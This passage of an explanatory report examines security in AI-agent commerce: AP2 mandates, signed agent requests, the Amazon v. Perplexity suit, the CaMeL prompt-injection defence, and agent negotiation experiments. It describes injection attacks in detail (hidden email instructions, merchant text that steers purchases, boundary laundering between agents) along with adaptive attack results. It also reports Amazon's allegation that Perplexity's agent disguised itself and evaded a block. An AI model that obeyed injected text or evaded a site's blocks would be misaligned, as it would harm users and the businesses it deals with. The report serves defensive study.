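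If the manufacturer later complains that it ordered a different bearing, whoever settles the dispute can recompute the hash of the checkout and confirm that both mandates and both receipts refer to it. The documents then show which part the supplier offered, what the manager approved and what the processor charged. They do not show what the agent read before the checkout, or which other bearings it rejected. AP2 also does not specify how long the parties must keep the documents, how they retrieve them or who bears the loss.

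### Buying later under standing limits

The manager may instead want the agent to buy overnight if the price falls. She then signs "open" mandates, which set limits instead of specifying a finished order. She could let the agent buy 4,000 bearings of either of two part numbers, from either of two suppliers, for at most $10,000 in total, with the permission expiring in the morning.

AP2 binds the open mandates to the agent's key, as DPoP does with tokens, so a copy is useless without that key. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that order and presents them with the open ones. The supplier checks the items and confirms that it is on the list of permitted merchants, and the payment companies check the amount and the payee. If a mandate contains a limit that the checking software does not recognize, the check must fail. The supplier can then ask the manager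 to approve the finished order directly.

| Document | Signer with the buyer present | Signer with the buyer absent | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Seller | Seller | Seller, against the mandate it receives |
| Open mandates | Not needed | Buyer or agent provider | Seller and payment companies |
| Closed Checkout Mandate | Buyer or agent provider | Agent | Seller |
| Closed Payment Mandate | Buyer or agent provider | Agent | Credential provider, payment processor and any card network involved |

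The agent reveals only the limits that each party needs to check, so the first supplier does not learn the name of the second. The $10,000 ceiling is in the Payment Mandate, which AP2 does not address to the supplier. But the token that the supplier handles may contain the payment mandates, so the manufacturer should make sure that the supplier cannot read the ceiling from it and use it in the next negotiation.

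Repeat purchases need a limit on the total as well. A mandate for one order a month of up to $10,000 would permit $120,000 over a year. AP2 has a separate budget limit for this, but somebody has to keep track of earlier orders.

Duplicate purchases are harder to rule out, because a limit on each order's amount does not catch them. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* requires the agent's software to withhold a second signature until it has a receipt rejecting the first order. Payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates but do not have to. The main protection therefore depends on the buyer or its agent provider writing the agent's software correctly. AP2 does not yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent.

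### Signed web requests: Visa and Mastercard

AP2 limits what an agent can buy without requiring the seller to trust the agent, and leaves identifying agents to other layers. Websites have traditionally recognized automated visitors by their internet address and the name of the browser or program they report. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, explains in *Securing agentic commerce* that a visitor can fake both. It proposed a method called Web Bot Auth, in which an agent signs its requests.

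Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same approach. The agent's software arranges selected parts of a web request into a standard text and signs it with a private key. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the merchant rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature with the agent's public key. A program that merely copies the agent's name fails the check because it lacks the private key. The signature also covers the time of the request, so an eavesdropper can't record a request and resend it later.

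VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* lists three kinds of information the agent sends. The first identifies the agent as trusted and shows whether it is there to browse or buy. The second shows whether the customer already has an account with the merchant. The third, which is optional, is payment data. The merchant, or a company such as Cloudflare working for it, checks the agent's signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

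A valid signature therefore shows that an agent approved by Visa sent this request and that nobody altered it on the way. None of the three kinds of information is a signed statement of what the customer agreed to buy, so an approved agent could send a validly signed request for the wrong bearings.

Mastercard's Agent Pay also builds on Web Bot Auth, so a merchant's first check is much the same. Mastercard and Google have developed a companion standard, Verifiable Intent, for recording what the user authorized the agent to do and when. This record can help settle a dispute but can't prevent a bad purchase.

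| Scheme | What it can prove | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The buyer approved this order, or limits that cover it | Whether the seller accepts this agent, and why the agent chose this product |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | An approved agent sent this request | Whether the buyer approved this purchase |
| Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | A recognized agent sent the request, and the user authorized certain actions | Whether the agent's choice served the user |

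The schemes can work together, since an agent could sign its web requests and also carry AP2 mandates. Merchants may have to support several of them. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three payment companies are trying to connect their schemes.

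### Valid signatures on manipulated choices

All these checks begin after the agent has read the seller's text. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) tested whether such text could influence a purchase under AP2's first version. They built a shopping system with four agents, all running on Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, and gave it the single task of finding basketball shoes for outdoor use. They used invented customer data and ran each of three conditions 10 times.

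The agent never favoured an irrelevant product when the product descriptions were ordinary. When one description contained a hidden instruction, the agent ranked that product first in all 10 trials, and in 6 of them the ranking clearly contradicted the customer's wishes. In the third condition, a malicious user typed instructions to obtain other customers' data. The system exposed another customer's data in 2 of the 10 trials and made a partial attempt in 3 more.

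With only 10 trials, the two successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%. The team wrote the attacks by hand and tested only one model and one shopping task. The customer also still has to approve the order before a top-ranked product is sold.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), by Louck, Dvir and Stulman, reports a larger test of version 0.2. It used Google's unmodified sample code for purchases with the buyer present. All the misleading text came from a merchant, and the user was honest. The study had three attacks:

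- The merchant's text told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. This worked in 90% of 50 scenarios.
- The text told the agent to change the order, for example by adding an item or raising a price. This worked in 56% of 50 scenarios.
- The text contained no instruction, only a false statement such as that a cheaper product was out of stock. The agent switched to a more expensive product in 73.3% of scenarios.

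These rates are probably close to the worst case. The researchers refined the wording of their attacks against an agent with no added defences and reported the results of the last round. They used the small, cheap Gemini models that the sample code specifies, and the third rate comes from a newer model than the other two. False statements worked on the older model only 23.3% of the time. They worked to some extent on all 17 Google models in the study, but only 1.2% of the time on one model from another company. A merchant can't tell from a valid mandate which model chose the product.

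The third attack shows most clearly why a signature is not enough. In the illustration, the supplier's catalogue lists two suitable bearings, at $2.40 and $2.50, and falsely marks the cheaper one as discontinued. The agent adds 4,000 of the $2.50 bearings to the order. The supplier signs a checkout for $10,000, the manager approves what looks like a reasonable order within her budget, and every signature is genuine. She pays $400 too much because the screen doesn't show the $2.40 bearing.

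Louck and colleagues propose a defence that mainly compares records. It ties each lookup of payment methods to the logged-in customer and checks the order against the products and prices that the merchant displayed. In their tests, these checks stopped the first two attacks without blocking legitimate orders. They can't stop the third, because the order matches the catalogue exactly. For this case, the software asks the buyer to confirm when the agent picks the more expensive of two matching products, unless the buyer has stated a budget. Because the manager set a $10,000 ceiling, she would not get this warning, the only one that could have saved her $400.

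*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to version 0.2 of AP2, including 8 rated "high" in at least one type of deployment. One difficulty is that a buyer may approve an order from a marketplace without being able to see which company supplies the goods. The researchers found no complete public AP2 deployment to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all 8 high-rated threats.

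The ranking depends partly on the scoring method. For each threat, the team averaged a standard severity score with a score for features specific to agents, such as autonomy and unpredictability, then multiplied the result by 0.97 because the attacks were laboratory demonstrations. Misleading an agent before the buyer signs is rated high, at (8.3 + 6.5)/2 × 0.97 = 7.2. Reusing an old mandate in a system with one agent on each side is rated medium, at (8.9 + 4.0)/2 × 0.97 = 6.3. By the standard severity score alone, reusing the mandate would rank higher.

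### The designers' reply

AP2 does not claim to prevent any of this. It assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and requires everyone to treat all agents as potential attackers. If an agent's choice is manipulated, AP2 relies on the merchant's signature to protect the offer from later changes and on the mandate's limits to cap the possible loss.

This is a reasonable aim for a payment protocol, which has no control over the models its users choose. How much it helps depends on how tightly the buyer sets the limits. If the best available price is $9,600, a ceiling of $10,000 limits overpayment to $400, while a ceiling of $50,000 would allow $40,400. Limits on products can be more effective. If the manager's open mandate permits only the part number for the $2.40 bearing, the supplier's software has to reject an order for the more expensive one, even if the agent concludes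 that the cheaper one is out of stock. But the purchase then fails if the cheaper bearing really is unavailable.

Louck and colleagues identify two gaps in the reply. First, Google's sample agent for purchases with the buyer present leaves the limits empty, so developers who start from it have no limits unless they add them. The sample agent for absent buyers does limit the payee and the amount. Second, an agent looks up payment methods before any mandate exists, so no limit in a mandate can apply to that step. An ordinary access check at the credential provider would stop an agent from looking up another customer's cards.

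When the buyer is present, the main protection is her attention when she reviews the final order. The approval fatigue that NIST warns about would weaken that protection, and so would a screen that shows only the agent's choice.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

These protocols are designed for agents willing to identify themselves and sellers willing to serve them. According to Amazon, neither condition was met when customers shopped in its store using Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI agent. Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco in November 2025.

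Amazon's complaint alleges that Comet's agent entered customers' accounts while presenting itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon says that it told Perplexity to stop and blocked the agent in August 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within a day to get around the block. Amazon brought its claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California statute. It argues that a program that shops for customers at another business should operate openly and respect that business's decision about whether to take part.

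In a public reply titled *Bullying Is Not Innovation*, Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user has the same permissions as the user. In its view, a shop has no more right to exclude a customer's agent than to choose her browser. It also accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to see advertisements that an agent would ignore. Both companies have money at stake, since Amazon sells advertising and has its own shopping assistants, and Perplexity wants people to use Comet.

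The legal dispute is largely about whether an agent needs the site's permission as well as the user's. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court for the western states held that users' consent did not entitle a company to keep using Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a provisional order barring Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store. She found strong evidence that the agent had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The appeals court temporarily suspended the order later that month, so the agent could continue to shop on Amazon. As of March 2026, no court had made a final decision.

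Amazon's case for requiring agents to identify themselves looks stronger than its case for refusing them. A shop can't investigate fraud or limit automated traffic if agents pass as people, and signing requests takes an honest agent little effort. But if Comet had signed its requests, Amazon could have blocked all of them with a single rule, including those from customers who wanted the agent's help. If shops may turn away any agent that identifies itself, developers have a reason to keep their agents disguised. An AP2 mandate would not settle the dispute either, because it proves only that the buyer consents to the purchase, not that the seller consents to the agent.

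### How a contract makes a specification compulsory

A shop that takes cards could end up having to support AP2 or Visa's protocol, even though no statute requires it. Visa and Mastercard set rules for the banks in their networks, and the bank that handles a shop's card payments writes the relevant rules into its contract with the shop.

The card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, already works this way. An industry council publishes it, and in most places the law doesn't require shops to follow it. But the card networks require it, so banks require it of the shops they serve. A shop that ignores it risks penalties passed on by its bank and, eventually, losing the ability to accept cards.

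A network can also shift liability instead of issuing a direct order. When US networks wanted shops to accept chip cards in 2015, they moved the cost of certain counterfeit fraud to whichever side had not adopted the chip. A shop could keep its old terminal, but it risked paying for that fraud. A network could similarly make sellers bear the loss on disputed agent purchases without a signed mandate.

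Visa's first specifications apply to its own network for now, according to Help Net Security's *Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol sets new standard for secure agentic transactions*. People from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group that is further developing AP2 and Verifiable Intent, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). FIDO can't make sellers adopt the finished specification, but Mastercard and Visa could put it into their network rules.

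Such rules would bind only those who take part in the network. If the pump maker pays its $9,600 invoice by bank transfer, the card rules do not apply, even though AP2's design allows for other payment methods. Within the network, the rules could cover more than technical checks. Card networks have long required shops that accept a type of card to accept it from every bank that issues it. A similar rule for approved agents would settle by contract part of what Amazon and Perplexity are disputing in court.

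## CaMeL: keeping a counterparty's text from steering the agent

AP2 is designed on the assumption that prompt injection will happen, and it limits the damage at the point of payment. The purchasing agent also needs protection earlier, when it reads what a supplier has sent. In the illustration, the supplier emails a final quote of $2.40 a bearing, or $9,600 for 4,000. Below the price, the email contains an instruction in white text on a white background for automated readers to forward all competing quotes to an outside address before ordering. An ordinary agent's model reads the email and the manager's request as one sequence, with no enforced boundary between them.

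Li and colleagues compare prompts to program code because prompts influence which tools an agent uses. Text the agent reads while running can do the same, so part of the "program" is unknown until then. Wording alone doesn't show which sentences are attacks. "Send the signed form to this address" can be a normal request in one supplier's email and an attack in another's. A well-trained model may judge such sentences correctly most of the time, but an attacker can keep rewording the sentence until the model gets it wrong.

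CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a design in which the model that chooses the actions never reads the email. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, and several newer designs build on it.

### A planner, a reader and an interpreter

CaMeL extends the dual LLM (large language model) pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts. A planner, the "privileged" model, turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A reader, the "quarantined" model, extracts information from outside text and has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.

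Suppose the manager asks the agent to order 4,000 B-20 bearings if the quote comes to $10,000 or less, and to email the order details to the supplier's contact. The planner could write this simplified program:

```
email = read_email("latest quote, supplier 17")
offer = ask_reader("Find the unit price and the contact's address", email)
if offer.price * 4000 <= 10000:
    order = create_order(supplier=17, part="B-20",
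                         quantity=4000, price=offer.price)
    send_email(to=offer.address, body=order)
```

The quote then passes through the system as follows:

1. Planning. The planner sees the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools. It finishes the program before the interpreter opens the email.
2. Fetching. The interpreter gets the email and stores it under the name `email`. The planner never sees the contents.
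3. Reading. The interpreter passes the email to the reader, which must return a number and an address. The hidden line may deceive the reader, but the reader has no means of forwarding anything.
4. Labelling. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything calculated from a labelled value, such as the total, inherits the label.
5. Checking. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function examines the tool, the inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.
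6. Acting. The interpreter places the order for $9,600 and sends the details.

The instruction to forward competing quotes has no effect, because the program contains no such step and nothing in the email can add one.

A cleverer line could make the reader return the attacker's address as the supplier's contact. The program would then send the order details to the wrong person without any extra step. Willison's separation of planner and reader does not prevent this, so CaMeL adds the labels and policies. For example, the manufacturer could allow order details to go only to addresses already in the supplier's record.

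### What the guarantee covers

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses the phrase "provable resistance" for designs of this kind. CaMeL's central property is control-flow integrity, which *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines as confining an agent to a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text may influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't create a new one.

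The property does not guarantee that what the text says is true. If the hidden line makes the reader report $2.50 instead of $2.40, the order still goes through, because the total is within the limit. The price is supposed to come from the supplier, so its label looks normal. A policy could compare the figure with the price the two companies agreed on, but only if the manufacturer has a trustworthy record of it.

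False information can also make the agent take the wrong branch of its plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. Suppose the manager wants a second quote unless the supplier's price expires today. The planner writes a branch for each case, and the supplier avoids the second quote by falsely claiming that its price expires today.

The guarantee also depends on a correct interpreter and a request that contains no outside text. If the manager pastes a paragraph from the supplier's email into her request, the planner treats it as hers. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, argue that CaMeL offers no sound guarantee over the arbitrary programs that agents write. In one of the gaps that Peters-Gill and colleagues found, a program sets `account` to the account on file and changes it only if the email mentions a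 new one. If the email doesn't mention one, `account` keeps its trusted label, even though the supplier's text determined the outcome. Retries are another gap, because each refusal by a policy can reveal something about the private data behind it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features inherited from Python, such as errors that change which code runs next, make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow. These criticisms mainly concern the labels, so they cast more doubt on the policy checks than on the separation of planner and reader.

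### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, banking and travel. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival defence, reports a test of CaMeL on this benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), compared with 59 under the rival system. The test used an adapted version of CaMeL's published code, and the people who ran it had their own design to promote, so a careful installation may get a different result.

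Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The team used no data policies, so a company that added some would probably see a slightly larger drop.

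Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. In the illustration, the supplier might reply that it needs a signed export form before it can ship. An ordinary agent could look for the form and fill it in, but CaMeL's program has no step for that. In some tests, an agent that could not find exactly what it needed returned something similar, and the program continued anyway. The purchasing agent could make the same mistake if the supplier quoted for a slightly different bearing. Somebody also has to document the format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code for outputs it hasn't seen.

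### When one agent writes to another

Peters-Gill and colleagues also built a version of AgentDojo in which a lead agent delegates to two to four specialists. They ran 949 attacked cases on each model.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
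| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL could not make GPT-5.5 any safer on this test because no attacks succeeded against the model even without it. The researchers caution that this result does not establish general immunity, since the benchmark's attacks may be too weak for the model.

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all worked the same way, which the researchers call boundary laundering. They demonstrated it with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction. The lead agent put the summary into its message to a notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider.

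Adding CaMeL to more agents doesn't solve this. The researchers prove that in any system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted text, some request will let that text shape another agent's plan. The proof assumes only that the agents can use one result in the next instruction.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions for the planner and values that the planner can refer to by name but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. No attack succeeded against this version on any of the five models, but it lowered the AssetOpsBench score by a further 3.2 points.

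Multi-CaMeL works for a hierarchy in which each agent trusts the one above it. The supplier's sales agent is outside the manufacturer's hierarchy, so the manufacturer would have to treat everything it sends as data.

### Checking the plan first, and operating a screen

CaMeL checks each tool call just before making it, so it catches a policy violation in the last step only after the agent has done all the earlier work. A rule about a whole task, such as "get a second quote before every order", is also awkward to express as a check on a single call.

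CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before it runs. It converts the program into a map of every path the agent could take, and a model checker searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner receives a description of the path and tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT sometimes rejects a safe plan. Rules that depend on actual values, such as a price, can still be checked only when the program runs.

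Agents that operate a screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues had the planner write a program covering the likely situations, while a separate model looked at the screen and answered the program's queries. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

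Branch steering is a serious problem here because a click has no fixed meaning that a policy could check. Almost every plan for using the web includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice and got the agent to click it. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code or asking a second model helps somewhat, but the researchers designed attacks to get around each check.

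### Simpler patterns

A company may not need all of CaMeL. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any task that depends on the results, such as comparing quotes |
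| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading anything from outside | Steps that turn out to be necessary later |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as a number, for a later step to combine | Details that don't fit the simple format |
| Dual LLM | A planner refers to outside values by name, and a reader without tools handles the contents | Decisions for which the planner would have to understand the contents |
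| Code, then execute | The planner writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Responses that the program did not anticipate |
| Context minimization | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Replies that depend on the details of the request |

Map-reduce would suit a purchasing department comparing ten quotes. A separate model reads each quote and returns only a price, and ordinary software picks the lowest. A supplier could still misstate its own price, but it couldn't affect how another model reads a rival's quote, for example by claiming that the rival had gone out of business. The department would lose remarks such as "we can deliver half the order early" unless it added a field for them.

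Context minimization protects an agent against its own user, so it could help the supplier, whose sales agent takes requests from strangers. The supplier's software could turn a buyer's message into a database query for current offers and then delete the message, so that a demand for a huge discount would not influence the reply. But the sales agent could then not bargain over what the buyer had written.

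### Trained resistance and filters

Most other defences leave the agent's structure alone and try to make the model, or a filter in front of it, better at spotting attacks. They cost less usefulness, but their test results can be misleading. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which means that the attacker adjusts the attack to the defence and keeps trying. Some of the defences were against prompt injection and others against users seeking forbidden output. Most had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers, and the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The results for prompt injection included:

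- Prompting. Two methods either mark which text is trusted or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95%.
- Training. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, went from 2% to 96%.
- Filters. Adaptive attacks beat three of four filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71%.
- Secret checks. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and looks for repeated tool calls. An attacker who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

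On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Five of the researchers had also worked on CaMeL, which was not among the 12 defences. The study therefore shows that the alternatives are weak against these attacks, but it does not test CaMeL against them.

Models have improved considerably since then. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers could see the conversation before writing their text, which real attackers usually can't, but they had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack.

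TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.77% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so about 0.21% of attacks still succeeded. OpenAI trained and tested the model with automated attackers from the same program, GPT-Red, so a different kind of attacker might do better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to about 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable.

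The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen.

### Repeated attempts

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk. Sending another email takes an attacker almost no effort. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, that chance is about 63% over 100 attempts. At 0.2%, it is about 18% over 100 attempts and 86% over 1,000. Keeping it below 1% over 1,000 attempts would require a success rate of about 0.001% per attempt.

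Real attempts are not independent, and several tests have measured the difference this makes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports the figures for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports those for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reports those for Opus 4.6.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Chance of a success if independent | Measured |
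|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overstates the risk in every row, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all scenarios have a 2% chance of a successful attack per attempt and the other half can't be attacked at all. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts, attacks have succeeded in only about 43% of scenarios. A company whose system is in the vulnerable half faces an 87% risk.

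Added safeguards reduce these success rates but don't change the pattern. For Opus 4.6, they lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. VentureBeat reports that in coding tests of Opus 4.8, safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 7.03% to 2.09%.

If CaMeL's interpreter works correctly, an email cannot add a step to the plan, no matter how many emails an attacker sends. An email can still deceive the model that reads it about a price, and the chance that at least one succeeds grows with every attempt. Training that model to resist deception is therefore still useful, because it would make false prices rarer, and CaMeL's policies would limit the loss from each one.

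The pump maker could reasonably use CaMeL to place orders, where the steps are predictable and mistakes are expensive. It could leave market research to an ordinary agent that has no confidential data and can't order anything. The company would have to pass the research to the ordering agent as data, because a pasted summary would reintroduce boundary laundering.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* considers the design well suited to companies that can't retrain a model but need control they can verify. The CaMeL results reported here come from benchmarks and laboratory demonstrations, which don't show how often its plans would fail on a real company's mail. Microsoft has developed a similar design, FIDES, which also tracks where information comes from and which PYMNTS lists among the company's defences. Foerster and colleagues explain that FIDES hides the tools' outputs from the planner and asks it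 for one action at a time, so the planner doesn't have to write the whole program in advance.

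## Market experiments: agents that bargain with other agents

CaMeL can stop a supplier's email from adding steps to the purchasing agent's plan, but it doesn't make the agent a good negotiator. In the illustration, an authenticated sales agent that sends no hidden instructions still tries to sell bearings for as much as it can. It may answer first and press for a quick decision, or ask friendly questions until it learns what the manufacturer can afford. Researchers have tested how well agents represent people in such dealings, mostly in simulated markets.

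### The first offer usually wins

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The larger version has 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searches the listings, messages businesses with questions, receives priced proposals and pays for one.

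The team scored each purchase as U = V × F − P. V is what the customer would gain from having the whole request met, which the team set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets the whole request and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the price paid. For a meal with an average price of $10, an agent that pays $9 for a full match gains $11 for its customer. An agent that pays $8 at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating loses $8 for its customer.

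The models included GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet and three smaller open models. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible total gains for customers. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced those gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (which ran with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted over a hundred, but its total still fell from 1,700 to 1,350, according to Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a blog post on the same experiments.

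Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead to more early proposals from unsuitable businesses, and that agents then accept one of these. Every model that could reliably complete a purchase chose the first proposal it received 60% to 100% of the time. The researchers estimate that answering first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but this figure is unreliable. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal only 4.5 times as often as the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first 93.3% of the time and the third 6.7%, which matches a 14-to-1 split of 15 purchases. If the sample was that small, one different choice would have halved the ratio.

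A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equal offers, but habitually taking the first offer does harm when a better one arrives later. The habit also gives businesses a reason to invest in faster replies instead of lower prices.

The team also let some businesses put fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors and prompt injections of two strengths in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two of the open models, an injection often sent every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on those two open models.

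No agent in this market learned from a bad purchase, and no business had a reputation at stake, whereas a real supplier caught inventing an award might lose years of orders. The experiment shows how certain 2025 models chose under one market design, but it can't show how much a real purchasing department would lose. The researchers think the design may have contributed to the trouble with long lists.

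### Deals that close at a poor price

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, on bargaining over a single product. The buyer has a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum. The seller always opens above the buyer's maximum, and the two have at most 10 rounds to agree. The buyer's agent is scored on its share of the range between the two limits:

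(buyer's maximum − price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − seller's minimum)

Suppose the pump maker can pay up to $2.50 a bearing and the supplier would accept $2.20. A price of $2.40 scores 0.33, and a price of $2.50 scores 0.

Nearly all the negotiations ended in a deal, but every model's average price score was at or near zero, so the agents were paying almost the most their users would accept. A second score compared each move with what a simple rule-based negotiator would have done. GPT-4.1 did badly on both scores in 95% of tasks. The other three models bargained diligently in roughly 90% of tasks but still got a poor price. Telling the agents to fight for their users helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its price score by 0.12, which would be worth $144 on the pump maker's order.

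*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) suggests one possible reason. The agents in the study accurately worked out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use it to get better terms, and the final terms depended heavily on the opening offers. Since the seller always opened in Microsoft's test, its high first price may have raised the final price.

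Buyers' agents do better than sellers' agents in some settings. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that the buyer came out ahead when only the seller was fully informed. The buyer's share of the available gain exceeded the seller's by 41 percentage points with Claude Opus 4.7 and by 19 with GPT-5.5. When only the buyer was fully informed, the seller generally had the advantage. Cosentino and colleagues also found that the informed side often gave things away for too little in return. A company therefore can't assume that a better-informed agent will get a better price.

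A bad price for one side is also different from a bad deal overall. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured the joint gain from supply contracts. When the buyer moved first, 98.4% of negotiations ended in agreement and captured 94.8% of the possible gain. But they took almost three rounds, compared with one in the theoretical ideal, and accounting for the delay reduced the captured gain to 66.7%.

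Microsoft tested a narrower range of conditions than its uniform scores suggest. The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, and the buyer had to bargain without the rival suppliers and future orders that a real purchasing manager relies on.

### When one side has the stronger model

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had agents trade people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed each of them for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Their agents then traded on the company's messaging system without consulting them. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

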